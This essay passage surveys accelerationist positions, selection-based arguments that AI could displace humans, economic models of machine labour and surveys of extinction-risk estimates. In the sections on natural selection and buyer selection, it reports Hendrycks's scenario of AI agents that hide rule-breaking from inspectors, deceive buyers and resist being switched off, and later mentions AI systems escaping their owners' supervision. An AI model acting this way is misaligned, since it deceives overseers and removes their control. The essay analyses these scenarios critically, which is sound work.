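Brassier and Negarestani both assume that people can take on such projects together. Edmund Berger denies this in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017). He begins with Marx's formula for capital, M–C–M′, in which money buys commodities that sell for more money, which then buys more commodities. In Berger's view, this growth spreads from trade into culture and politics and makes society ever more complex. Planners have to observe and classify whatever they want to control, and eventually there is too much for them to observe and classify.

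His most striking evidence comes from Ross Ashby, a cybernetician who in the 1940s built machines called homeostats. Each machine kept changing its own state until it and the others settled into equilibrium, and each had 25 possible states. Four of them, fully connected, therefore had

$$25^4 = 390{,}625$$

possible combinations, and they settled in a couple of seconds. A hundred of them would have $25^{100}$ combinations, or about $6\times10^{139}$, and finding an equilibrium by chance would take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger concludes that governments could stabilise society only by cutting down the number of things in it, which would mean restricting the movement of people and goods and suppressing new tools.

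The figure for a hundred homeostats applies only if every machine is connected to all the others. If we divide them into twenty-five separate groups of four, they all settle in the same couple of seconds. Real societies are somewhere between these two cases, and Negarestani describes complex systems as nested levels that a political project can learn to work through. Steering also seldom requires everything to be in equilibrium. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, and they largely succeeded without a plan for the world economy. Berger allows that controllers might get their way by obstructing technology, but he thinks this is unlikely, which is a claim about what people will do rather than what they can do.

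Berger says nothing about whether humans will survive. A reader replied that nobody would have reason to care about acceleration unless it served human interests, and that he preferred his own accelerations "conditioned by basic human interests". Berger does suggest leaving large institutions and trading outside the state's reach, which people would have to be around to do. A later defence, *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, denies that the position amounts to doing nothing and recalls Deleuze's call to make yourself worthy of the process, which someone could follow without expecting to outlive it.

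### The physics of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, came from people in technology rather than philosophers. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022. Studio Dirt reports that *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. In the transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon describes overcoming a nihilism in which everything seemed pointless because the universe would eventually run down. He and his friends bonded over making fun of AI safety and of effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good.

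Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the theory. It has roughly these steps:

1. Life began through dissipative adaptation, a process proposed by the physicist Jeremy England, in which matter rearranges itself so as to take in energy and make copies of itself.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
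3. Evolution is one case of this, and intelligence is a faster one, because it finds resources more quickly.
4. States and companies are larger organisms. Competition moves resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
5. Top-down control fails in a system this complex, and it suppresses the variation on which adaptation depends.
6. People should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".
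7. To spread to the stars, intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware, and people should work on that directly.

The sixth step, about what people should do, doesn't follow from the first five, which are about what happens. A commenter on the post illustrates this with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because, he says, the universe wills her death and the nutrients in her body will feed younger things. Even if he is right about the nutrients, she still has a reason to want treatment.

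Verdon could fill the gap by adding that more intelligence is good. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* comes close to this with the phrase "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". But then he no longer needs the thermodynamics, since anyone who wants more intelligence already has a reason to build it. If he argued instead that resisting the universe is futile, he would face the same difficulty as Land, since he also complains that regulation slows progress. Negarestani also expects humanity to be revised, but he is more careful here, because he holds that reason sharpens the difference between what is and what ought to be.

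The physics doesn't support the second step either. The word "exponentially" comes from a theorem named after the physicist Gavin Crooks. For a small system whose surroundings are at temperature $T$, it compares the probability of a process with that of its exact reverse:

$$\frac{P(\text{forward})}{P(\text{reverse})}=e^{Q/kT}.$$

Here $Q$ is the heat released into the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to run backwards. A burning log gives off a lot of heat, and smoke and ash don't turn back into logs.

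Verdon needs something else, a comparison between two different futures. If processes $A$ and $B$ start from the same state, dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{(Q_A-Q_B)/kT}\times\frac{P(A\text{ reversed})}{P(B\text{ reversed})}.$$

The first factor favours the process that releases more heat, but the second can outweigh it. Suppose $A$ releases more heat than $B$ by $10kT$. The first factor is then about 22,000. If the reverse of $A$ is a million times less likely than the reverse of $B$, then $A$ is still about 45 times less likely than $B$. A dry log, for example, would release far more heat by burning than by lying in a shed, yet it may lie there for decades.

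England's idea is also narrower than Verdon's use of it. It is that matter driven by an outside source of energy can sometimes settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy. This may help explain how life began, but it isn't a way to rank civilisations. A universe that favoured dissipation also wouldn't necessarily favour minds, since the Sun, which has no mind, gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

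Verdon bases the fifth step on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half an economy's capital is in firms growing at two per cent a year and half in firms growing at ten, average growth is six per cent, and it begins to rise by 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms' share of capital grows. Once those firms own nearly everything, little variance remains and average growth almost stops rising, unless new kinds of firm appear. Verdon is right that imposed uniformity would slow adaptation, but competition also reduces variety. "Fitness" here means only the rate of growth, so if people ran the slower firms and machines ran the faster ones, average fitness would rise as the people's share of capital shrank.

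### Whose machine is it?

Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and writes that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He doesn't ask for anyone to die, but his goal would still be met if no biological humans remained. He also thinks there is no need to worry that the machines might be unconscious, because unconscious intelligence would lose out in competition. Here he assumes, without giving evidence, that intelligence becomes conscious when it grows large enough. Whether conscious machines would be acceptable replacements for people is a further moral question.

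Andreessen shares Verdon's faith in unregulated markets, but in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) he claimed that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that people "will always be the masters of technology". The two men can agree as long as growth also benefits people. But if a power station could either heat a city or run machines that would add more to the world's intelligence, the machines should get the power by Verdon's principles, whereas a pro-human techno-capital machine would heat the city. History gives Andreessen some support, but his claim covers all of the future, and Land argues that machines will stop depending on people.

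Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen within weeks in *My techno-optimism*, a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). He too believes that most technology leaves people better off, but he treats highly capable AI as a possible exception. He thinks a superintelligent AI submitting to biological humans would be an "incredibly unstable balance" (quoted in ForkLog). This view contradicts Andreessen's claim about mastery.

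Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. Unchained explains that the "d" stands for defensive, or perhaps decentralized or differential. The idea is to favour technologies that protect people over those that help an attacker when choosing what to speed up. Better air filters and faster vaccines, for instance, would make an engineered virus less dangerous whoever released it. They would do so without putting anyone in charge, which matters to Buterin because he thinks accelerationists and their opponents both have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

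This is the most practical reply to e/acc because it steers technology through many separate choices instead of one grand plan. It works less well for tools that are equally useful to attackers and defenders, such as an AI that finds flaws in software. It's also unclear what would count as a defence against something much cleverer than the people defending themselves. Buterin suggests that people connect their brains to computers so that they still take part in the thinking. He would thus risk changing humans to some degree to keep them from being displaced.

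Far-right terrorists also call themselves accelerationists, but they mean the use of violence to provoke wider conflict and bring down the existing order.

### Where the positions stand in 2026

By the start of 2026, few people still used the name left-accelerationism. Srnicek and Williams had largely dropped it by 2015, when their book *Inventing the Future* almost never mentioned accelerationism, as Galloway points out. In November 2025, Noys wrote that what remained of the movement on the left had taken "more sober and restrained forms". He thought the right-wing versions had lasted better, and he placed e/acc in the upper levels of the corporate world. That fits the welcome Land received in San Francisco. It also means that the accelerationists closest to the technology are those who trust the market to direct its development, and they haven't agreed on whether the market has to keep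 humans.

| Position | What is accelerating? | Can anyone steer it? | Does human survival matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Capital, which he identifies with technology | No | No |
| Left-accelerationism | Technology, once free of capitalism | Yes, through collective planning | Yes, though people may change their bodies |
| Rationalist inhumanism | Reason's revision of what it is to be human | Yes, through shared reasoning and collective projects | Reason must continue; for Negarestani, its bearers need not be biological |
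| Unconditional accelerationism | Capitalism's feedback and the complexity it creates | No collective can, though individuals can adapt | Berger leaves it open |
| E/acc (Verdon) | Intelligence and its capture of energy | Not from the top down, though people can speed it up or slow it down | Only as one possible carrier of intelligence |
| Andreessen | Markets and technology together | Yes, people always will | Yes |
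| D/acc (Buterin) | Technology in general, with defence to come first | Yes, by many separate choices | Yes, possibly with brains linked to computers |

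## Would competition push humans out?

Competition could push people out of the economy even if nobody wanted it to. If some kinds of worker, firm or mind copy themselves faster than others, or earn more and reinvest it, they will eventually make up most of the world. Humans take about twenty years to raise and need food, houses and sleep. Once machines can do the same work for less, the human share of the world will shrink.

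This argument doesn't depend on a theory of capital, reason or entropy, and most people who make it hope to prevent what it predicts. Land's feedback loop explains why an economy might keep speeding up. This argument adds selection as the reason machines might replace the people in that economy, a step Land left out.

### Natural selection without biology

Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes, and his theory applies to anything that meets three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three:

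- Variation: individuals differ. Companies and armies will adapt AI agents to different jobs and give them different rules.
- Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: each new version resembles earlier ones. Developers copy old systems, modify them, or reuse their designs and training data.
- Differing success: some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of what works, and rivals imitate it.

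An equation named after the geneticist George Price measures the effect. If $z$ is a trait and $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves, the average of the trait changes in each round of copying by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second covers differences between an individual and its copies, for example when engineers correct a fault. Hendrycks imagines some agents that follow the rule "don't break the law" and others that follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose the two kinds start in equal numbers, and firms make 120 copies of the lax kind for every 100 of the strict kind because lax agents earn more. If nobody corrects them, the strict agents' share falls from 50 to 45.5 per cent in one round and to 2.5 per cent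 after twenty.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will tend to be selfish, meaning that their behaviour spreads their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Such agents might appear useful without being so, or make themselves hard to switch off. He doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would help people. Animals return favours when they benefit from doing so, but humans would soon have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also help their relatives, but people and AIs are not related.

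The three conditions are enough for selection to occur, but they don't determine which traits will win. Dogs evolved from wolves under all three conditions and became tamer. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, users left Internet Explorer for Chrome because Chrome worked better. His definition of selfishness is also so broad that it covers an AI that takes over a clerk's job exactly as its owner asked, and it would cover a power loom. For agents to become deceitful as well, deceit has to remain more successful than honesty.

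His historical evidence is more persuasive. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Later programs taught themselves and played better, but nobody could inspect their reasoning in the same way. Developers valued transparency but gave it up because the systems without it performed better.

### Beings with no time for enjoyment

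Selection favours whatever raises success, and that may not include the things people value. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways this could go wrong among uploads. In the first, uploads buy parts of their thinking from specialists. An upload rents a module that does arithmetic better than it can, then one for language, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves lose business. Eventually there may be great wealth and advanced technology but no conscious beings left to benefit from them.

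In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. An upload that spends its evenings on music and friends produces less than a rival that works through the night, so the rival can afford more copies of itself. Bostrom calls beings that stay conscious and keep their enjoyments "eudaemonic agents", after the Greek word for flourishing.

One could reply that play and showing off must be useful, since humans and other animals have always done both. A peacock's tail, for instance, shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it. Bostrom answers that much display serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying wouldn't need. Displays also lose their use when there is an easier way to check the same quality. Lenders look at a borrower's bank statements rather than his expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.

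This answer shows only that enjoyment could disappear. Bostrom concedes that minds organised roughly like ours may turn out to be the most efficient, and that we have no strong reason to think his scenarios are the default. He mainly wants to undermine the confidence that evolution will keep leading to better things because it has so far. Present humans are in what he calls a disequilibrium, since most people could have far more descendants by donating to sperm or egg banks, but hardly anyone cares to. Selection has not adapted us to modern life because human generations are long, but it would act much faster on minds that could copy themselves in minutes.

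### An economy of copied minds

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) works out what such minds would earn. He imagines that someone offers to finance a copy of an upload who practises contract law. The copy would start with no possessions and would have to repay the cost of its computer. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. She applies the same reasoning to each further copy, and keeps agreeing until wages in contract law have fallen to the lowest she would accept. Other lawyers can't stop this by refusing to copy themselves, since one willing lawyer could fill the whole profession.

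Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage. It amounts to

$$\text{wage}=h+\frac{T}{n}+e,$$

where $h$ is the cost of running the mind, $T$ the cost of training it for the job, $n$ the number of trained copies that share this cost, and $e$ whatever extra it takes to get two good minds to compete for the work. If running a mind costs $5,000 a year and training costs a million dollars spread over ten thousand copies, each copy can work for about $5,100 plus the extra. Few human lawyers could live on that.

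Yet Hanson expects humans to do well. He argues that total wealth would rise even as wages fell. The summary of his later book *The Age of Em* (an "em" is an emulated mind) describes humans living "comfortably on the margins" of a society where most members work for near-subsistence pay. In a conversation reported by Econlib, he agreed that humans could stay well above subsistence while far more numerous machines earned only enough to subsist. Such humans would have to live on investments or other people's generosity, since their wages couldn't support them.

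The model assumes, as a passage on Econlib makes explicit, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing with each other. A few volunteers would be enough to satisfy the first assumption. The second could fail if a union or a government limited copying, though the limit would have to apply wherever the computers were. Nobody can upload a brain today, but companies already run many copies of a single AI model at once, so the reasoning about wages also applies to any software that can do a whole job.

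### When institutions stop needing people

A similar change could start from present institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy and, more importantly, because these systems can't function without human work and thought. If AI ends that dependence, people will also have less power to steer them.

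In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. People earn money by growing, shipping and brewing coffee, and their customers pay for it with money earned from their own work. If machines did that work, the money would no longer go mainly to workers, and producers would have less reason to make what workers want.

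States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which has limited what even dictators can do. Automated forces might not refuse. Culture has had a limit too, because harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them. An ideology that killed all its followers would die out, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

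People also cannot rely on one system to correct another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would have money again, but it would come from a state that no longer depended on them.

The comparison with oil supports part of this argument. Oil revenue has helped several governments rule without their citizens' consent. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one through half a century of large oil revenues. The order of events therefore matters, and strong institutions may survive even if the state loses the dependence on its citizens that helped create them. Norway is only a partial test, however, because its officials and soldiers are still human.

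*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for sharing the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong. Chip factories and data centres are extremely expensive, and investors fund them because they expect customers. If people lost their wages before machines had created another source of demand, sales and investment would fall, and AI might stop improving. That would delay the process but would not by itself restore people's influence.

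### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose that AI-run firms begin with 1 per cent of the economy, that human-run firms have the rest, and that each group reinvests enough to grow at a steady rate. If the growth rates are $g_A$ and $g_H$, the AI-run firms reach half the economy after

$$t=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{1+g_A}{1+g_H}\right)}\ \text{years}.$$

The table uses 3 per cent for $g_H$ and covers the worst case for people, in which no human owns any part of the AI-run firms.

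| Growth of AI-run firms | Years until they are half the economy | Human-held wealth by then | Years until they are 99 per cent | Human-held wealth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70 | 7.9 times the start | 140 | 63 times the start |
| 50% a year | 12 | 1.4 times the start | 24 | 2.1 times the start |

Human-held wealth grows by 3 per cent a year in both cases. After 140 years of the slower case, people own a hundredth of all wealth but are 63 times as rich as at the start. The faster case may not last to the end, because the AI-run firms would by then be about two hundred times the size of the whole starting economy, and energy or materials could run short well before that.

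Humanity's share of the world's resources could therefore shrink without humans going extinct. Bostrom distinguishes two senses of being "outcompeted": a species can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share. He still calls the second a disaster, because most resources would go to purposes he thinks worthless. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might live better than anyone does now and achieve their goals for themselves and the species, but they would have little hope that human values would shape the future.

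### How people could become poor

People would become poorer in absolute terms only if something else went wrong, such as a rise in the price of necessities. In the slower case, after 140 years the economy is about 6,300 times its original size, while people have only 63 times as much money. If the supply of land is fixed and rents always take the same fraction of total income, rents are also 6,300 times as high. People can then rent only a hundredth as much land as before, which is too little to feed them with present farming methods. If they own the land, however, the higher rents make them richer. Rents would rise less if machines preferred deserts or outer space.

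Wages could fall for a related reason. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that better technology might keep pay stable or even raise it at first, but that land and energy would eventually hold it down because investment can't produce more of them. A standard production function shows how much depends on the details. Let output be

$$Y=A\,K^{a}\,R^{b}\,L^{1-a-b},$$

where $A$ is technology, $K$ is machines and buildings, $R$ is land and energy, and $L$ is the number of workers, with AI workers counted as equal to human ones. Each worker's wage is then proportional to $A\,K^{a}R^{b}L^{-(a+b)}$. Take $a$ as 0.35 and $b$ as 0.05. If AI multiplies the number of workers by a thousand and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If firms also build a thousand times as many machines and buildings, wages fall by only 29 per cent, and a 41 per cent improvement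 in technology cancels the loss. The outcome is worse if land and energy matter more than this, or if technical progress slows down, as Epoch AI expects in the long run.

A decade of rising pay would not refute the prediction, because pay could rise shortly before it collapsed. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the simulations of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then crash before it has taken over all of them.

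*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a short path in which capable AI is widely adopted, people lose their paying jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The last step requires that savings, relatives and the welfare state all fail. Even in an economy rich enough to support everyone, they could fail because people had lost their property or political power. Bostrom notes that robbery could happen openly, as in a coup, or through governments passing laws that favour the stronger side. Poor voters can demand a share of the wealth, but only while governments have to respond to their votes.

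### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 100 contracts or translate 50 pages, and a person can draft one contract or translate two pages. The AI gives up two contracts for every page it translates, while the person gives up only half a contract. So the person should translate while the AI drafts.

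But comparative advantage alone doesn't determine how much the person will earn. If chips are scarce and an hour of AI work costs $500, a page of machine translation costs $10, and a person who translates two pages an hour can earn $20 an hour. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for 50 cents an hour, a page costs one cent, and the person earns two cents an hour, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. Food won't get cheaper by as much, because growing it takes land and energy. A smallholder could still live on food she grew herself, but a tenant would need money for rent.

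Horses were in the tenant's position when tractors arrived. They could still do some work relatively well, but it no longer paid for their hay. The objection therefore has force only while something keeps machine labour scarce, such as a shortage of chips or power, or buyers who insist on human workers.

### Who owns the machines?

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own the machines that replace their labour. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experts who expect AI to replace much or even nearly all human labour, but think that people will remain in the economy as owners and consumers. If humans kept a tenth of the shares in all AI-run firms and spent little of the profit, their share of total wealth would never fall below a tenth. In the long run, their wealth would grow almost as fast as the firms.

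Competition might still gradually reduce human ownership, since Land was right that owners who reinvest everything pull ahead. Suppose human-owned AI firms pay out enough in dividends to grow at only 8 per cent a year, while firms without human owners grow at 10 per cent and begin with 1 per cent of the market. The ownerless firms would take about 250 years to reach half the market, which is slow enough for people to notice and respond. Land didn't explain how machines would take control from their owners, but Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves, and that machine labour could become too fast and complicated for its owners to supervise.

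Average wealth also doesn't show how that wealth is distributed. A few thousand families could hold humanity's entire tenth while everyone else had neither wages nor shares. Humans would still be rich on average, so an argument that relies on human ownership needs to include a way for ordinary people to own something.

### Selection by buyers and regulators

People also do much of the selecting, as they did with dogs and browsers. Customers can refuse agents that cheat them, and regulators can fine the companies that make such agents. In the earlier example, firms made 120 copies of lax agents for every 100 of strict ones. If inspectors convert a tenth of the lax agents into strict ones each round, the strict agents' share settles at 60 per cent instead of falling towards zero. If they convert a sixth or more, which is enough to cancel the lax agents' advantage in copying, the lax agents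 eventually almost disappear.

Hendrycks replies that buyers can select only on what they see. Rewarding an AI for answers that sound right also encourages false answers that sound right. If lax agents could pass for strict ones, inspectors would catch fewer of them, perhaps none. Buyers also face what Bostrom describes as a public goods problem. A million people may all want a world with room for human life, but each knows that a single purchase makes no difference, so each buys the cheaper machine-made product.

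Bostrom proposes addressing this last problem by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising the kinds of mind that people care about, so that those minds become the fitter ones. He argues that this would not be unnatural, because laws and customs have always helped determine who prospers.

### One authority to end the competition

A country that taxed its most productive machines would grow more slowly than one that didn't. For this reason, Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution permanently. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a self-enforcing moral code. A singleton would have no outside rivals to overtake it, so it could protect beings that spend time on unproductive activities such as music.

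"Only" may be too strong over a few generations. Suppose two countries start out equal, but one grows at 10 per cent a year and the other at 9 per cent because it protects its people. After seventy years, the first is about 1.9 times the size of the second. Small countries survive next to much larger ones today. Bostrom himself suggests that even in a general struggle for resources, some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side early and bargain for lasting protection. His argument is stronger where growth rates differ widely, or where faster growth leads to military superiority.

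Some people expect such a lead to end the competition quickly. In this view, which Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine, the first government or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily disarm its rivals and shut down every other AI programme. This would stop selection between competing powers if the winner could control its own AI. The winner's rulers would then decide what to protect, and a dictator could keep machines from taking over while leaving almost everyone else without any say in the future.

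## How likely is the end of humanity, how soon, and can it be stopped?

Nobody has a method for calculating how likely humanity is to end, so we have only estimates, which differ widely. In the largest series of surveys, the median AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable at five to ten per cent. Some researchers put it at 50 per cent or more, while a group of skilled general forecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 below half a per cent. The argument from competition explains how people might be displaced, but it doesn't include any probabilities.

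### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading venues in 2022, and 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

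| What is the probability that... | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same? | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years? | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For example, answers of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 per cent have a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

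All three questions combine extinction with disempowerment (the displacement reading). A researcher who answers 10 per cent could mean 9 per cent for disempowerment and 1 per cent for extinction, or the reverse. Amadori and colleagues likewise put both outcomes under a single "extinction doctrine". The first two questions also have no time limit, so they aren't about the near future.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 respondents. On the first question, the mean rose to 18.3 per cent and the median doubled to 10 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

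The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. In 2023, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least 10 per cent. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median jumps from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half answer 10 or higher. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, and they probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

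Portfolio mentions another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

### Wording and missing answers

In the 2023 results, the question about AI ending humanity through a loss of control got higher answers than the question about AI ending humanity in any way. This is a contradiction, because the first outcome is one case of the second and can't be more likely. Perhaps respondents found the outcome easier to imagine once the question named a cause.

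The wording of a question can have larger effects. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think their own respondents' quantitative training may protect them somewhat from such effects.

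The low response rate also matters, because if everyone who ignored the 2023 survey thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt such an extreme bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 per cent of those who answered a question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so that figure did not come from committed worriers. The bias could even run the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

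For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' first question. The 10% figure is close to the surveyed researchers' own estimate, but the models learned from human writing, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

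### Specialists and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 defined extinction more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, report these medians for AI as the cause, by 2100:

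| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. Under this definition, eight billion people ruled by machines would count as survivors, so the figures do not cover displacement.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and it's unclear how far that skill extends to forecasts for 2100. They have also underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament, they gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust both groups' forecasts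 of AI progress, the superforecasters' slightly more, but it doesn't test their forecasts of extinction.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each speaker's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence could in principle settle both questions, although the most direct evidence on the second would be a failure that nobody could recover from.

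### Newer panels and individual warnings

The expert panels of 2026 mostly asked about disasters smaller than extinction. In spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people. The institute also scores its panel's shorter-term forecasts as the results come in. No survey has been able to score forecasts of extinction, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, AI probably won't kill us all, but the odds are still worrying.

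According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10 per cent if safeguards don't improve. "Catastrophic" here means over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A large enough computer failure could cause such losses without killing anyone, so this 10 per cent isn't comparable to the 10 per cent in AI Impacts' survey.

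In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports these figures and adds that 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is small, and "major risk" could mean many things.

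Individual researchers have made more alarming predictions. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50 per cent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

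The time limits make a large difference. With a constant yearly risk $p$, the chance of disaster within $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the risk is constant from year to year, Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent in a decade means about 1.05 per cent a year, or 65 per cent over a century. The median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5 per cent per century, or about 0.05 per cent a year. Hubinger's estimate is thus at least twenty times higher, even though the survey also counted disempowerment. But the risk may not be constant, and someone who thinks the next decade is decisive might give nearly the same probability for ten years as for a hundred.

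These researchers know the technology well, but their estimates are still guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said "nobody knows how to estimate it".

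### The record of dated predictions

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Three later forecasters have done better, though the main event they predicted has not yet happened.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
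| Hans Moravec (1988) | Computing power equal to a brain's for $1,000 | 2030 | Came early, by his estimate of the brain |
| Moravec (1988) | Robots with human intelligence are common | Within fifty years | Not yet |
| Ray Kurzweil (1999) | People create most text by speaking | 2009 | False |
| Kurzweil (1999) | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Partly true |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The Singularity | 2045 | Still open |

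In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that figure around 2017, but they didn't think like people, because that also required the right software and years of further progress. Moravec's forecast was right about the trend in hardware, which supports his expectations about minds only indirectly.

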